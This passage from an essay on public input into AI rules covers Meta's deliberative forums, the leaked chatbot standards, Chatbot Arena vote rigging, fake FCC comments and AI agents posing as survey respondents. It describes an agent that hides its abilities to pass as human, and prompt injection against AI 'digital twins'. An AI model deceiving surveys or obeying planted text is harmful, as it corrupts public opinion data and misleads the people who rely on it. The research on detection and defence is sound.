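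Chang and colleagues checked for bias by comparing participants' opinions before the event with the control group's. The two groups differed significantly on three proposals in Brazil, two in Spain and one in the United States, roughly what chance would produce. In Germany they differed on 13 of 36. German participants were generally more cautious than the control group, rating the proposal to let informed users have romantic relationships with chatbots at 3.8 rather than 4.8.

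Chang and colleagues describe the German differences as small and note that both groups were usually on the same side of the scale. The cause was probably dropout. About 60 percent of the invited Germans did not take part, while only 19 percent of the control group failed to finish the second survey. Those who agreed to spend a weekend discussing chatbots are likely to differ from those who only had to complete another survey.

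More importantly, this check cannot detect the first and biggest loss of people, the two-thirds who were not interested in the forum. They are missing from both groups, because participants and controls had all said they were interested. A close match therefore shows only that participants resembled other volunteers. YouGov weighted the results by characteristics such as age, gender and education, but this does not correct for an interest in AI.

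Some evidence suggests that self-selection affected the American sample. Before the event, 60 percent of the American participants had used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot. Seven months earlier, Pew had found that 14 percent of American adults had tried ChatGPT. Use was growing, and Stanford's question covered more products than Pew's, but a fourfold difference is hard to explain by those factors alone.

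Support for letting people use chatbots however they like, including for romance, was 20 to 30 percentage points higher among American chatbot users than among non-users. Before the event, 37 percent of American participants supported this. If the gap was 25 points, about 47 percent of users and 22 percent of non-users were in favour. In a population where only a quarter of people had used a chatbot, overall support would have been about 28 percent. Chang and colleagues found that the two groups generally moved closer together after deliberating, so the final ratings may depend less on the proportion of users. But the forum's results probably make the public look somewhat more permissive than it was.

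Meta's open invitation therefore has a similar weakness to Anthropic's screen, although Meta's participants did not have to pass a test. Meta offers technology, internet access and childcare to people who need them. This removes some practical obstacles but does little to attract people who find the subject boring.

### Learning or persuasion?

Meta influenced the 2023 forum at several steps. It chose the four countries, all of which have many Meta users, and worked on the design with Stanford and the Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy. Meta also says it develops the educational materials with Stanford and other outside experts. An advisory committee vetted the materials and also provided many of the experts who answered participants' questions, so a blind spot shared by its members could have affected both the materials and the answers. Stanford describes the panels as made up of competing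 experts, while Meta calls the panellists "industry experts".

Meta's criteria for choosing a topic also limit what participants can criticise. A topic has to affect "an entire governance category, not just a single product", so participants can discuss whether chatbots in general should use personal data but not what a particular Meta product does with it. Democracy Technologies takes almost the opposite view, that company consultations are most credible when they deal with the company's internal affairs.

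After the 2023 event, the share of participants who thought that AI has a positive impact on their lives rose from 66 to 75 percent in Spain, 56 to 61 percent in Germany, 50 to 54 percent in the United States and 78 to 82 percent in Brazil. Meta sells AI products, so this change in opinion suits its commercial interests.

Participants became more critical of chatbots in some respects, which simple persuasion by the sponsor would not explain. The share who agreed that chatbots replicate biases in their training data rose by nearly 12 points in the United States and 11 in Spain. Concern about privacy and data security rose by about 10 points in Germany. Participants also turned against the undisclosed use of past conversations, a practice that could be commercially valuable to a company like Meta.

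But learning does not explain the optimism well either. Knowing what a hallucination is gives nobody a reason to think that AI has improved their life. Germans improved most on the quiz, yet their optimism rose about half as much as that of Spaniards. (With only four countries, this is weak evidence.)

Other explanations are at least as plausible. The share of participants who had ever used a chatbot rose by 7 to 12 points around the time of the event, and some of the new users may have enjoyed it. Other participants may have formed an opinion for the first time. If 8 percent began with no view on AI's impact and three-quarters of them ended with a positive one, the positive share would rise by six points without anyone changing their mind. People who have just spent a pleasant weekend discussing AI may also feel better about it.

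So the rise is not good evidence of either learning or persuasion. Stanford does not report the control group's answers to this question, which would at least show how much of the change came from taking part. Testing Meta's influence over the information would take a different experiment, in which an organiser randomly gave half the participants a briefing the company had helped write and the other half one by its critics, then compared their conclusions. An advisory committee can catch false or lopsided statements, but it can't show how much the choice of true statements affected the result.

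### The 2024 and 2025 forums

In October 2024, Meta and Stanford held a forum on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for a user. According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025), nearly 900 people from India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey took part, and another 1,033 were in control groups. Participants discussed how proactive, personalised and humanlike agents should be. The samples averaged fewer than 180 people per country. Freeman Spogli Institute's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, a Stanford research brief, describes them as representative with respect to gender. In Turkey, the share of participants who had used AI rose from nearly 70 percent before the forum to 84 percent after it.

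Optimism rose again, by 8 to 12 points in every country except South Africa, where it rose by 1. A third AI forum, in November 2025, covered AI wearables such as smart glasses, which Meta sells. Optimism among its 319 American participants rose from 38 to 47 percent (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, 2026). Optimism has now risen in all ten national samples, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

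Treating participants' final views as public opinion can also be misleading, as the American figures show. The starting level of optimism fell from 50 percent in 2023 to 38 percent in 2025, which suggests that Americans who had not attended a forum were growing more pessimistic. The 2025 participants finished at 47 percent, so a company that quoted only that figure would overstate the optimism of Americans who had not attended by about nine points.

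Deliberation made participants more protective of privacy in their views on the glasses themselves. Opposition to glasses that always process their surroundings and record automatically rose from 55 to 73 percent, while support for letting users control both functions rose from 73 to 86 percent. Participants made an exception for accessibility, because constant processing could help people with disabilities interpret their surroundings without granting permission each time. A yes-or-no vote on automatic recording would not have captured this exception.

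In the wearables forum's quiz, the share of participants who could describe "frontier AI" rose from 51 to 79 percent, but the share who knew what data language models use barely changed, from 12 to 13 percent. Stanford concludes that deliberation clarified definitions but did not necessarily improve understanding of how AI works.

More than half of the participants had also prepared with a chatbot that answered questions only from the event's briefing materials. This restriction probably prevented some errors, but it made the briefing's omissions harder to notice. Participants could ask the chatbot to clarify the case for smart glasses, but it could not give them an objection missing from those materials. Afterwards, 20 percent agreed that the discussion platform had sometimes tried to influence the group's opinions, though 87 percent rated the event as valuable.

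Unlike the 2023 report, Stanford's American report on wearables compares participants with the control group only before the event, so readers cannot tell how much of the change in opinion came from the deliberation.

Also in November 2025, Stanford ran an industry-wide forum on AI agents with Meta, Microsoft, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Cohere, which builds AI models for businesses. It involved 503 people in the United States and India. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* names some of those who vetted the briefing materials, including the Collective Intelligence Project (Anthropic's partner in 2023), the Center for Democracy and Technology, and academics from two Indian institutions. Some of them also served as experts.

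Participants supported agents for repetitive or low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones. They were more open to riskier uses if the agent needed the user's approval before completing an action. According to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, people in both countries preferred agents that adapt to their culture, but wanted the agents to ask about it instead of inferring it from their location or language.

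Having several sponsors makes it harder for one company to tilt the agenda towards its own product, and naming the reviewers lets outsiders judge their independence. But all six companies could benefit if people come to trust AI agents, so sharing the sponsorship doesn't remove the bias towards encouraging that trust. Cohere's chief AI officer, Joelle Pineau, responded that the results underscored the importance of the company's existing "key focus areas". Meta's vice president for AI policy said that technology serves people better when it reflects their feedback. Neither statement named anything the company would change. Stanford planned another industry-wide forum for 2026, with more companies.

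### Romantic chatbots and Meta's internal rules

Meta's 2026 overview of its forums lists one product change that resulted from them, a tool called mute assist that detects speech automatically. The company gave it to creators on Horizon, its virtual-reality platform, after the metaverse forum. The overview lists no change from the AI forums. Broxmeyer had written of the 2023 results only that teams were reviewing them and that they could help plan future work.

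One topic from 2023 can be checked independently because journalists later obtained Meta's rules for its chatbots. The table shows what percentage of participants, after deliberation, favoured each of three proposals about romance.

| Proposal | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train chatbots to limit conversations to friendly companionship, not romance | 78 | 78 | 77 | 73 |
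| Let informed users use chatbots in any way they like, including romance | 38 | 37 | 37 | 37 |
| Let users interact with chatbots in any way they desire within the law, informed or not | 64 | 47 | 48 | 42 |

The answers are not entirely consistent. In Brazil, 78 percent favoured the limit on romance and 64 percent favoured allowing anything legal, so at least 42 percent supported both. Some may have meant that companies should set limits but that the law should not punish users who get around them. Others may just have agreed with whatever sounded reasonable, even after a weekend of discussion.

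Before the forum, Americans under 45 were 20 to 40 points more supportive of romantic and other unrestricted uses than older Americans, and much of the gap remained afterwards. A strict limit would therefore have overridden the views of many younger adults. But large majorities in every country wanted to keep chatbots friendly, and Meta's briefing materials can't have created those majorities, because 68 to 78 percent already held this view before the forum began.

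Reuters reported on August 14, 2025 that Meta's document "GenAI: Content Risk Standards" allowed chatbots to engage a child in romantic or sensual conversations (carried by Dawn as *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids*, 2025). One example in the document described an eight-year-old as a "work of art", according to The Decoder's *Meta updates its AI chatbots to block conversations with teens* (2025). The document, more than 200 pages long, defined what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the chatbots. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved it, according to the Reuters reporting also carried by Global News.

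Meta confirmed that the document was authentic. According to the Office of Senator Markey's *Letter to Meta on AI Chatbots*, the company said it had removed the passages on flirting and romantic roleplay with children after Reuters asked about them, and later called their inclusion an error. Chatbot romance with adults also occurred in practice. In Tech Policy Press' *A Conversation with Jeff Horwitz on Meta's Flawed Rules for AI Chatbots*, the Reuters reporter discusses a companion story about a retiree who never returned home after a flirtatious Meta chatbot invited him to New York.

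The 2023 participants had wanted chatbots to stay friendly with everybody, but Meta's written standards allowed romance even with children. Stanford had published the participants' views in April 2024, 16 months before the Reuters story.

This does not prove that Meta read the findings and rejected them. The company had not promised to adopt any proposal, and the people who wrote the standards may never have seen the results. None of the 36 proposals in Stanford's comparison mentioned a user's age, so the forum did not cover what chatbots should be allowed to do with children. That was a serious gap, because public opinion on this question would probably have been overwhelmingly on one side.

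Still, Meta deleted the passages within weeks in response to a news agency's questions, while the forum had no visible effect on them in more than a year. The Decoder reports that Meta later updated its chatbots to block romantic conversations with teenagers. The change was narrower than what the participants had wanted, and it followed a public scandal.

The charge of participation washing is stronger here than for OpenAI's 2025 survey, because OpenAI reported which proposals it had adopted, deferred or refused. Meta says that forum results "ultimately inform the development of our products and policies" and promises to publish updates on how it implements them. Meta could start by listing the proposals that most participants in its AI forums supported and saying which ones its chatbots follow.

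### The Colorado deliberation

Stanford has also used Deliberative Polling on AI legislation. *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, describes an October 2025 poll of 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado about proposals in Colorado's AI law. The control groups had 273 and 67 people, respectively. The law covers systems that make predictions or decisions about people, not chatbots. Participants discussed AI in workplaces, healthcare and housing, consumers' rights, and the legal responsibilities of companies that build or use such systems.

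This deliberation was easier to check than Meta's forums because its proposals came from a published law. Anyone could compare participants' views with the law's text and later amendments. Meta's participants rated general principles, and the company's actual rules became public only because of a leak. Elected legislators also had the final decision, rather than a company whose products the rules would restrict.

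Colorado's legislature had passed the law in 2024 but delayed its enforcement from February to June 30, 2026, Government Technology reports. In the meantime, consumer advocates and the technology industry argued over revisions. StateScoop's *Colorado releases new AI policy framework* reports that a state working group unanimously agreed on a proposal on how companies should disclose AI's role in hiring, housing and lending decisions, and who is responsible when something goes wrong. Rodriguez, a lawmaker quoted in *AI policy group makes recommendations* (Birkeland, 2026), prioritized giving consumers access to the decision and an opportunity to correct it. Forum participants had discussed much the same issues five months earlier, but it is unclear whether the working group used their conclusions.

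Stanford's page on the event does not list a funder. This omission matters because each side of the dispute had an interest in the outcome and could have had reason to pay for a deliberation. Meta's participants at least knew, or could find out, whose forum they were attending.

The Colorado sample was also too small to guide a state law by itself. With 52 participants, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points, so 60 percent support in the sample could mean anywhere from about 46 to 74 percent support in the state. A group making up 5 percent of Coloradans would have had two or three people in the sample.

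## Manipulated votes and fake participants: Chatbot Arena, net neutrality and survey bots

An interested party can sway a public input process by supplying the participants, even if it doesn't control the agenda or briefing. It can vote many times, pay someone to submit comments in other people's names, or send AI agents to answer a survey. Open web pages are the easiest target, but fake participants also threaten paid online panels like those that supplied people for Meta's forums and the PRISM dataset.

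### Rigging votes on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, launched in 2023, is a website where anyone can type a prompt, compare answers from two unnamed AI models and vote for the better one. The site ranks the models by these votes, and a high rank is valuable advertising. Developers who receive the votes can also train on them, which lets voters influence how models behave, although nobody designed the site to set behaviour rules.

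Chatbot Arena hides the models' names so that people judge only the answers. But models have recognisable styles, and software can often identify which one is answering. In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) simulated how far someone with such software could raise a chosen model's ranking.

The obvious way to raise a model's rank on Chatbot Arena is to wait for the model to appear and then vote for it. This is slow because the site had more than 190 models, and each appeared in only about 1 percent of comparisons. Other researchers had estimated that climbing one place would take more than 10,000 votes for a low-ranked model and more than 20,000 for a high-ranked one. A daily limit on votes from each internet address could probably prevent this kind of manipulation.

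Min and colleagues found a method that needs far fewer votes. Chatbot Arena uses the Bradley-Terry formula, as most reward models do, so a model's score depends partly on how strong its opponents are. If model T has often beaten model X, votes that raise X's score also raise T's. Someone rigging the rankings can therefore use every comparison on the site, even those without T. In simulations, a few hundred such votes were enough to improve a model's rank. Phi-3-small rose 15 places through rigging, whereas about 27,000 ordinary votes moved it only one place.

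Min and colleagues ran these tests on about 1.7 million past votes, to avoid corrupting the live site. The results show that the ranking could be rigged, but they don't show that anyone had done it. The site already looked for bots and unusual voting patterns, and it discarded votes when an answer gave away the model's name. In September 2024, the team told the operators about the weakness. It also tested several defences and concluded that the site needed stronger ones.

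### Private testing by large developers

A developer could also gain an advantage on Chatbot Arena without any fake votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined 2 million comparisons involving 243 models and found that the site let a few developers test many unreleased versions in private and publish only the scores they liked. Meta tested 27 versions in a single month before releasing Llama 4.

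Picking the best of many scores inflates the result even if every voter is honest. If the 27 versions are equally good and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average. If the versions differ in quality, picking the winner also finds one that voters prefer, which is a reasonable use of testing. But the site did not guarantee that the version it ranked was the one the developer offered to the public.

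Large developers also received more of the voters' data. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI and Google each got about a fifth of it, while 83 open-weight models (which anyone can download) together got less than 30 percent. In one experiment, raising the share of Chatbot Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70 percent increased its win rate from 23.5 to 49.9 percent on a test with similar prompts. A developer with the data can learn what Chatbot Arena's voters like, which may not be what other users want.

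Most of the study's team works at Cohere, whose models compete on the site. Singh and colleagues disclose this and say they began investigating because the site seemed to show a Cohere model too rarely. They raised the issue with the operators in November 2024. The next month, the operators published a policy promising consistent treatment, but the team continued to see disparities.

Singh and colleagues recommend that Chatbot Arena permanently publish every score, including those of private versions, and cap how many versions a developer can test at once, for example at three. Publishing every result would also be useful for public input on AI behaviour. A company that runs five surveys about a rule and publishes only the most favourable one has the same advantage as a developer that publishes only its best score.

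### The net neutrality comments

The best-documented case of invented public opinion is the US Federal Communications Commission's (FCC) 2017 consultation on repealing its net neutrality rules. These rules barred internet providers from blocking or slowing websites, or charging companies more for faster delivery (Arbel, 2021, *New York Attorney General*). About 18 million of the more than 22 million comments the FCC received were fake, according to a 2021 report by New York's Attorney General, Letitia James, summarised in The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality*.

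Some 8.5 million of the fakes came from a campaign for repeal by Broadband for America, an industry group. The group paid outside firms $4.2 million to create the appearance of grassroots support, according to NYSSCPA's *NY AG James Says Broadband Industry Flooded FCC with Fake Comments* (2021). That is about 50 cents per comment. In a statement carried by WBFO (2021), James said that marketing companies lured people to websites with freebies, took their identities and fabricated their responses. beSpacific's *Fake Comments* (2021) recounts that one comment supporting repeal bore the name of Kenneth Langsam, who had died seven years earlier.

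Fake comments also came from the pro-net-neutrality side. A single college student in California apparently submitted about 7.7 million, nearly as many as the industry got for its $4.2 million.

Three of the firms that generated comments for the industry agreed to pay $4.4 million in penalties and forfeited profits, according to Next TV's *New York AG Report Slams Broadband Net Neutrality Campaign*. The Attorney General found no evidence that the broadband companies knew about the fraud, and did not find that they had broken New York law, but she wrote in her report, quoted by Law&Crime, that their conduct "raises serious concerns". A contractor paid to deliver a certain number of supporters has a reason to invent them, and not asking how it found them protects the client.

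The fake comments may not have changed the FCC's decision, because its chairman, Ajit Pai, already favoured repeal, as Today's General Counsel's *AG Report* (2021) points out. But they made repeal look popular and buried about 4 million genuine comments, and the Attorney General's findings came out long after the repeal. An AI company that invites comments on its behaviour rules would be at least as vulnerable, since a language model can now word every fake comment differently.

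### AI agents as survey respondents

Instead of using an open comment page, sponsors can pay a survey company for participants. But most online panels are opt-in, and some people who sign up lie about who they are. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes people who trade panel accounts and tips for getting into surveys they don't qualify for. AI agents could make this kind of fraud much easier.

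In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built an agent that answers surveys as an invented person with a set age, education and home state. It remembers its earlier answers and can imitate human reading times and typing errors. In 6,000 trials of questions designed to catch inattentive respondents, it made ten mistakes. It also hid abilities that would have exposed it, for example by declining every request to write a Fortran program.

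Westwood then told the agent to give answers favourable to one party. When that party was the Republicans, the share of the agent's personas who would vote Republican for president in 2028 rose from 38 to 97 percent. The personas still reported their original party affiliation, so a pollster who checked the sample's balance of parties would not have noticed the manipulation. Westwood also looked at seven national polls from the last week of the close 2024 election, which averaged 1,599 respondents, and calculated that between 10 and 52 such fakes could have changed which candidate led.

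The study won a prize from the journal that published it, according to Dartmouth's *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study* (2026), but other survey researchers think it overstates the danger. In *Reply to Westwood* (2026), Rothschild, Barari and colleagues object that completing one survey is much easier than staying on a well-run panel undetected, because the panel tracks each account's devices and behaviour over time. The journal rejected their reply. One of them works for the survey platform Prolific, and another used to advise it. Their objection is still fair, because Westwood didn't test his agent on a live panel, and he acknowledges that an attacker would have to create accounts and get them selected.

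Recent measurements suggest that the share of AI-written survey responses depends heavily on the platform. A study funded by Prolific found likely AI text in fewer than 1 percent of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but in about 16 percent of 400 responses from Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk), according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*. Westwood pointed out that outsiders cannot check Prolific's detection tool.

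Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) published tests for detecting AI agents in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They first tried the tests on 211 people who took the survey in person, and only 2.4 percent failed. On seven online platforms, the failure rate ranged from 6 percent on Prolific to 41 percent on a service that used MTurk. Some of those who failed may have been people who pasted in answers, so these rates do not give the exact share of AI agents.

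Zhang and colleagues also commissioned an agent from a designer who knew their tests and could practise on the survey. It was never caught, but each run cost $6.23, and the survey paid $1. The researchers find this reassuring, since nobody would run such an agent to earn the dollar. It is less reassuring for a survey about AI behaviour rules, because a company with a stake in the outcome would be trying to influence the results, not earn the payment. The company would still have to get its accounts onto the panel, but the agents would be cheap compared with what the broadband industry spent.

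Even agents with no political purpose can bias a survey about AI. When Zhang and colleagues asked respondents how ethical it is to use AI to complete online surveys, those who failed the tests gave an average rating of 2.47, compared with 1.04 for those who passed. On the service that used MTurk, removing those who failed lowered the average from 2.33 to 1.22. If a developer surveyed a panel containing such agents about how its chatbot should behave, some of the answers would come from chatbots.

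### Fake majorities and fake minorities

The number of fake votes an attacker needs depends on how the process combines votes. Suppose a developer asks on an open website whether its assistant should explain what to do until a doctor is available, and 600 people say yes and 400 say no. A firm that sells online medical consultations can reverse the result with 201 fake votes, winning by 601 to 600. At $6.23 each, these would cost about $1,250. If the process has only 1,000 places, about 167 fakes are enough, because each one also takes a real voter's place.

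Group-aware consensus, the score Anthropic used in 2023, would be much harder for a fake majority to exploit, because it multiplies the approval rates of the different opinion groups. But it is easier for a small bloc to sabotage. Suppose 1,000 real participants form two equal groups, and 90 percent of each approve of the statement. The score is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, above the cut-off of 0.723 in Anthropic's experiment. The firm then adds 50 fake participants who vote alike on everything and form a third group, in which approval is 5 percent:

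0.9 × 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.04

The statement fails, although about 86 percent of all participants, including the fakes, still approve of it. If the software had put the 50 fakes into one of the two existing groups, approval in that group would have fallen to 82 percent and the score to 0.74, which is still enough to pass. The attack works only if the fakes form a separate group. They can do this more easily than 50 real people who agree on little else.

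The bloc gains only a veto, but that is enough if the firm likes what the assistant does without the rule. A company selling consultations, for example, would benefit from an assistant that simply sends people to a doctor.

The same veto could protect a real minority, but any rule that gives a small group disproportionate influence also gives it to anyone who can imitate such a group. The max-min rule has this weakness too, because a fake bloc can pose as the worst-off group. Selecting statements in proportion to their support is safer, because 50 fake participants among 1,000 might win one place on a list of 20 statements but couldn't remove anyone else's.

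A compromise is to treat a veto as a reason to investigate rather than a final decision. The organiser could meet the dissenting group and ask what its members would lose. People who live hours from a clinic can explain their loss, and their neighbours can confirm it, while a firm would struggle to produce 50 convincing impostors. However, this lets the sponsor decide which objections are genuine, and a sponsor that dislikes an objection has an incentive to doubt it.

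Fake respondents also make it harder to learn what real minorities think. In a Pew Research Center study, *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, Mercer (2026) reports that insincere respondents tend to claim to be under 30 or Hispanic. Suppose 50 people in a sample of 1,000 say they belong to a minority, and 15 of them are lying. Those 15 are only 1.5 percent of the sample but 30 percent of the apparent minority group. Publishing results by group can help protect minorities, but it can also mislead if the sponsor has not checked the data carefully.

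### Manipulating AI stand-ins for citizens

Some researchers want AI models to take part in decisions on people's behalf. The doctoral thesis *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) calls these models "digital twins". In 2022, volunteers in Brazil chose between pairs of policies from the two main presidential candidates' programmes. Models trained on some of these choices predicted the rest better than the assumption that everyone supports whatever their own side's candidate proposes.

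AI stand-ins that read other people's opinions can be attacked in a new way: someone plants text that the model treats as an instruction. Gudiño-Rosero simulated this with data from a 2023 deliberation in the UK. Planted text can amplify some views, suppress others or shift the group's apparent consensus, depending on how opinion is divided and on the rhetoric the text uses. If one model writes the conclusion for everybody, a single planted comment might reverse a result that would take 201 fake participants to overturn in a vote.

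The thesis investigates a defence that combines a filter for suspicious text, further training of the model, and a structured format for opinions. The format leaves less room for hidden instructions, but it may also make it harder for participants to give reasons the designers did not expect, such as distance from a clinic.

A sponsor could also ask a model, instead of the public, what people would say. According to Pew Research Center's *Q&A* (2026), research has found that AI estimates of public opinion tend to stereotype groups, represent Republicans less well than Democrats and understate disagreement. Whoever writes the model's instructions would also have great influence over the answers, as Westwood's experiment with partisan instructions showed.

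### Catching fakes by their behaviour

Survey companies usually look for fake respondents by checking how people answer. Mercer compared two such methods with an identity check, using an opt-in survey of 11,114 American adults from November 2024. One method used trap questions, such as whether the respondent had ever visited the International Space Station (10 percent said yes). The other was a commercial service that tests people before they start the survey. The identity check matched names and addresses to a commercial database of registered voters. The table shows the percentage of respondents each method would have removed, and how often two signs of bad data appeared among those who remained.

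| | No check | Trap questions | Commercial service | Voter database |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents removed | 0 | 18 | 48 | 64 |
| Said yes to at least 10 of 15 unrelated questions | 7 | 1 | 2 | 12 |
| Gave a nonsensical or otherwise problematic written answer | 12 | 7 | 5 | about 12 |

Trap questions worked well given how few people they removed. But they caught careless and dishonest humans, while Westwood's agent never failed one by claiming to have done something impossible. Fake participants also tend to say yes, which makes every proposal look more popular than it is. This is a particular danger for processes like Anthropic's, where participants vote "agree" or "disagree" on statements.

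Cleaning the data did not always make the results more accurate. All three methods slightly increased the survey's overestimate of Democratic support in the 2024 election. Bogus respondents tended to say they had voted for the winner, Donald Trump, so their false answers had partly offset another error in the sample.

Tests meant to detect AI agents can also exclude real people. Zhang and colleagues discarded several tests that more than 16 percent of their in-person participants failed. Westwood warns that harder language and logic tasks would filter out people with less education and non-native speakers. The most effective single test Zhang and colleagues found uses typing patterns. It wrongly flagged no one in their in-person sample, but a sponsor should check whether it flags people who dictate their answers or type with assistive software.

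Keeping tests secret also conflicts with letting outsiders check them. In a commentary on Zhang and colleagues' study, *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies*, Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026) argue that the operators of AI agents can learn from every published set of tests which behaviours to avoid. But if a developer discards votes on the basis of secret tests, the public can't know whether it discarded only fakes. An independent auditor with access to the tests and the rejected votes could reduce both problems.

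### Identity checks

Identity checks meant to stop one person from voting 201 times can also exclude valid participants. The check in Mercer's study would have thrown out nearly two-thirds of the sample, because only 49 percent of respondents agreed to give their name and address, and the database matched 73 percent of those. Most of the people removed would have been valid respondents who valued their privacy or weren't registered to vote.

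The check even favoured bad respondents. Among people who gave their contact details, 12 percent said yes to at least ten of the 15 questions, compared with 3 percent of those who refused. Some bogus respondents gave details that matched a real voter, though the details may not have been their own. The fake net neutrality comments had also used real people's identities.

Face scans and checks of official documents would be harder to fool, although Westwood notes that confirming who starts a survey doesn't guarantee that a human finishes it. Stricter checks also exclude more people. Tchernichovski and Jacoby expect refusals to be most common among undocumented workers, political minorities, people outside rich Western countries and anyone with a reason to avoid a registry. Many of these people could be badly affected by how an AI system treats them. If the sponsor has a copy of their passport,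 people may also be less frank about erotica or sexual health, which developers need rules on.

A sponsor can limit the damage by having an independent body check identities and pass on only confirmation that each participant is a different person. The sponsor then never learns who said what. This wouldn't reassure people who fear the registry itself, so they need a way to contribute without it.

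### Closed random samples and disclosure of funding

A closed random sample keeps out most fake participants because nobody can volunteer. Pew Research Center picks American home addresses at random and invites people by letter. Each person has one account, takes fewer than two surveys a month and earns about $11 for each, so someone who used an AI to answer would make at most about $22 a month. In Pew's hypothetical example, a person running five bots on opt-in panels could make $30,000. The method also works against an attacker with a political motive, because a firm that cannot choose who receives the letters cannot get 201 accounts into the sample.

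Random sampling is expensive, and some people will ignore the invitation. A list of addresses misses people with no fixed home, and no such list exists for a chatbot's users worldwide. A developer could sample randomly from its own accounts, but this would exclude everyone who doesn't use the product and include any fake accounts. Random sampling can also miss the few members of a small minority who understand a particular problem, and they can't volunteer to explain it if they aren't selected.

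Requiring campaigns to disclose who pays for them excludes far fewer people, though some small groups may depend on donors who fear being named. With disclosure, the FCC could have learned in 2017 that millions of apparently unpaid supporters came from an industry campaign, but the rule would not have affected the student, who needed no funding.

The best way to set AI behaviour rules is probably to let anyone submit arguments but let only a random sample of people vote. Anyone could point out that some users live hours from a clinic, and the firm selling consultations could make its case too. The organiser would put each argument to the sample once, so 201 copies would have no more weight than one. The firm could still try to bury an inconvenient argument under thousands of others, particularly if an AI model sorts the submissions. And 50 real people who live far from a clinic would get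 a hearing, but the sample could still vote against them.

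## Industry influence on official AI rules: the EU code of practice and a California ballot measure

AI companies can influence a public process under their own names, without fake participants, because officials want to meet them, they can afford lobbyists, and they know things about their models that outsiders don't. The best-documented case is the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, written in 2024 and 2025. The code lists the dangers developers should look for and reduce in their models, so it affects the rules they later write for how those models behave.

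### How the Commission organised the drafting

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT and Gemini. Lawmakers added these models to the Act late in the legislative process and left the provisions on them relatively vague, according to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026). The code of practice was meant to fill in the details. Signing it is voluntary, but a company that signs and follows the code has a simple way to show that it complies with the Act, while a company that doesn't sign has to prove compliance some other way. Much of what the law requires in practice therefore depended on who shaped the code.

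The AI Office, a unit of the European Commission, appointed 13 independent experts to chair the process and write the text. Nearly 1,000 people attended the online opening session on 30 September 2024. By the end, the Commission counted over 1,400 participants, more than 1,600 written submissions and 40 workshops. Four working groups met after each draft. One covered transparency and copyright, and the other three covered systemic risks, meaning the large-scale dangers of the most capable models.

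Companies that develop such models ("providers") could attend the working groups and also had separate workshops with the chairs. The first workshop was on 23 October 2024, three weeks before the first draft came out. The chairs based that draft on an open written consultation and the providers' workshop, and the working groups discussed it only afterwards. Providers had more workshops in later rounds.

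Two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, investigated the process using interviews and leaked lobby papers. Many of their sources are anonymous. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* describes working groups in which participants could not unmute themselves or type comments. They submitted questions through an online tool, others voted for the ones they liked, and the AI Office normally considered the top ten. The Commission says that participants could give verbal feedback. Both accounts may be true, because people could apply in advance for a speaking slot, though the deadline sometimes fell before the document came out.

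Choosing the top ten questions by votes is also an aggregation rule that works badly for minorities. Suppose 200 people attend, and eight of them work on discrimination against disabled people. If the ten leading questions have 20 votes each, a question about disability with only those eight people's votes is not asked. By contrast, eight providers who shared a concern could raise it in their workshop.

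Civil society groups had long asked for a workshop too, but they got one only after the third draft, in March 2025. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a fundamental rights organisation, recalls that the organisers told them only minor changes were still possible.

The campaigners also objected to the consultants who supported the AI Office. According to insiders, the consultants prepared meetings and reviewed or summarised written submissions. The lead firm, Wavestone, had a contract to help French companies adopt Microsoft's Copilot. Another, Intellera, belongs to Accenture, which sells generative AI services. *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reported that the two groups raised these ties with the European Ombudsman, who handles complaints about EU institutions. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the campaigners that such ties are not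 automatically a conflict of interest, though they may be a problem from a democratic point of view. The campaigners don't claim to have found a slanted summary. But a chair facing 1,600 submissions may read little more than the summaries, which would give the people who write them influence over the code.

### The Commission's reply and Google's complaint

The European Commission denied any "structural favouring". A spokesperson told Euronews that all participants had the same opportunity to engage "through the same channels" (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). This is hard to reconcile with the Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024), which announced that providers would have workshops "in addition to" the working groups.

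That announcement contains a better defence, which is that providers have to follow the code and, according to the Commission, Article 56 of the AI Act is the basis for involving them directly. *Regulating AI Agents* likewise reads the Act as giving providers the leading role and everyone else a supporting one. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain called the arrangement a possible compromise, since the Act did not oblige the Commission to include civil society. Access was still unequal, though it had a basis in a law that elected legislators had passed.

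Google complained of the opposite imbalance. In a meeting with the Commission in January 2025, it said that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers. Google was right about the numbers, since the reported list of invited providers had just over 30 names, against about 350 other organisations. But the chairs did not decide the text by majority vote, and outnumbering the providers gave the other participants little advantage when they were muted and the providers could talk to the drafters directly.

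### From access to influence

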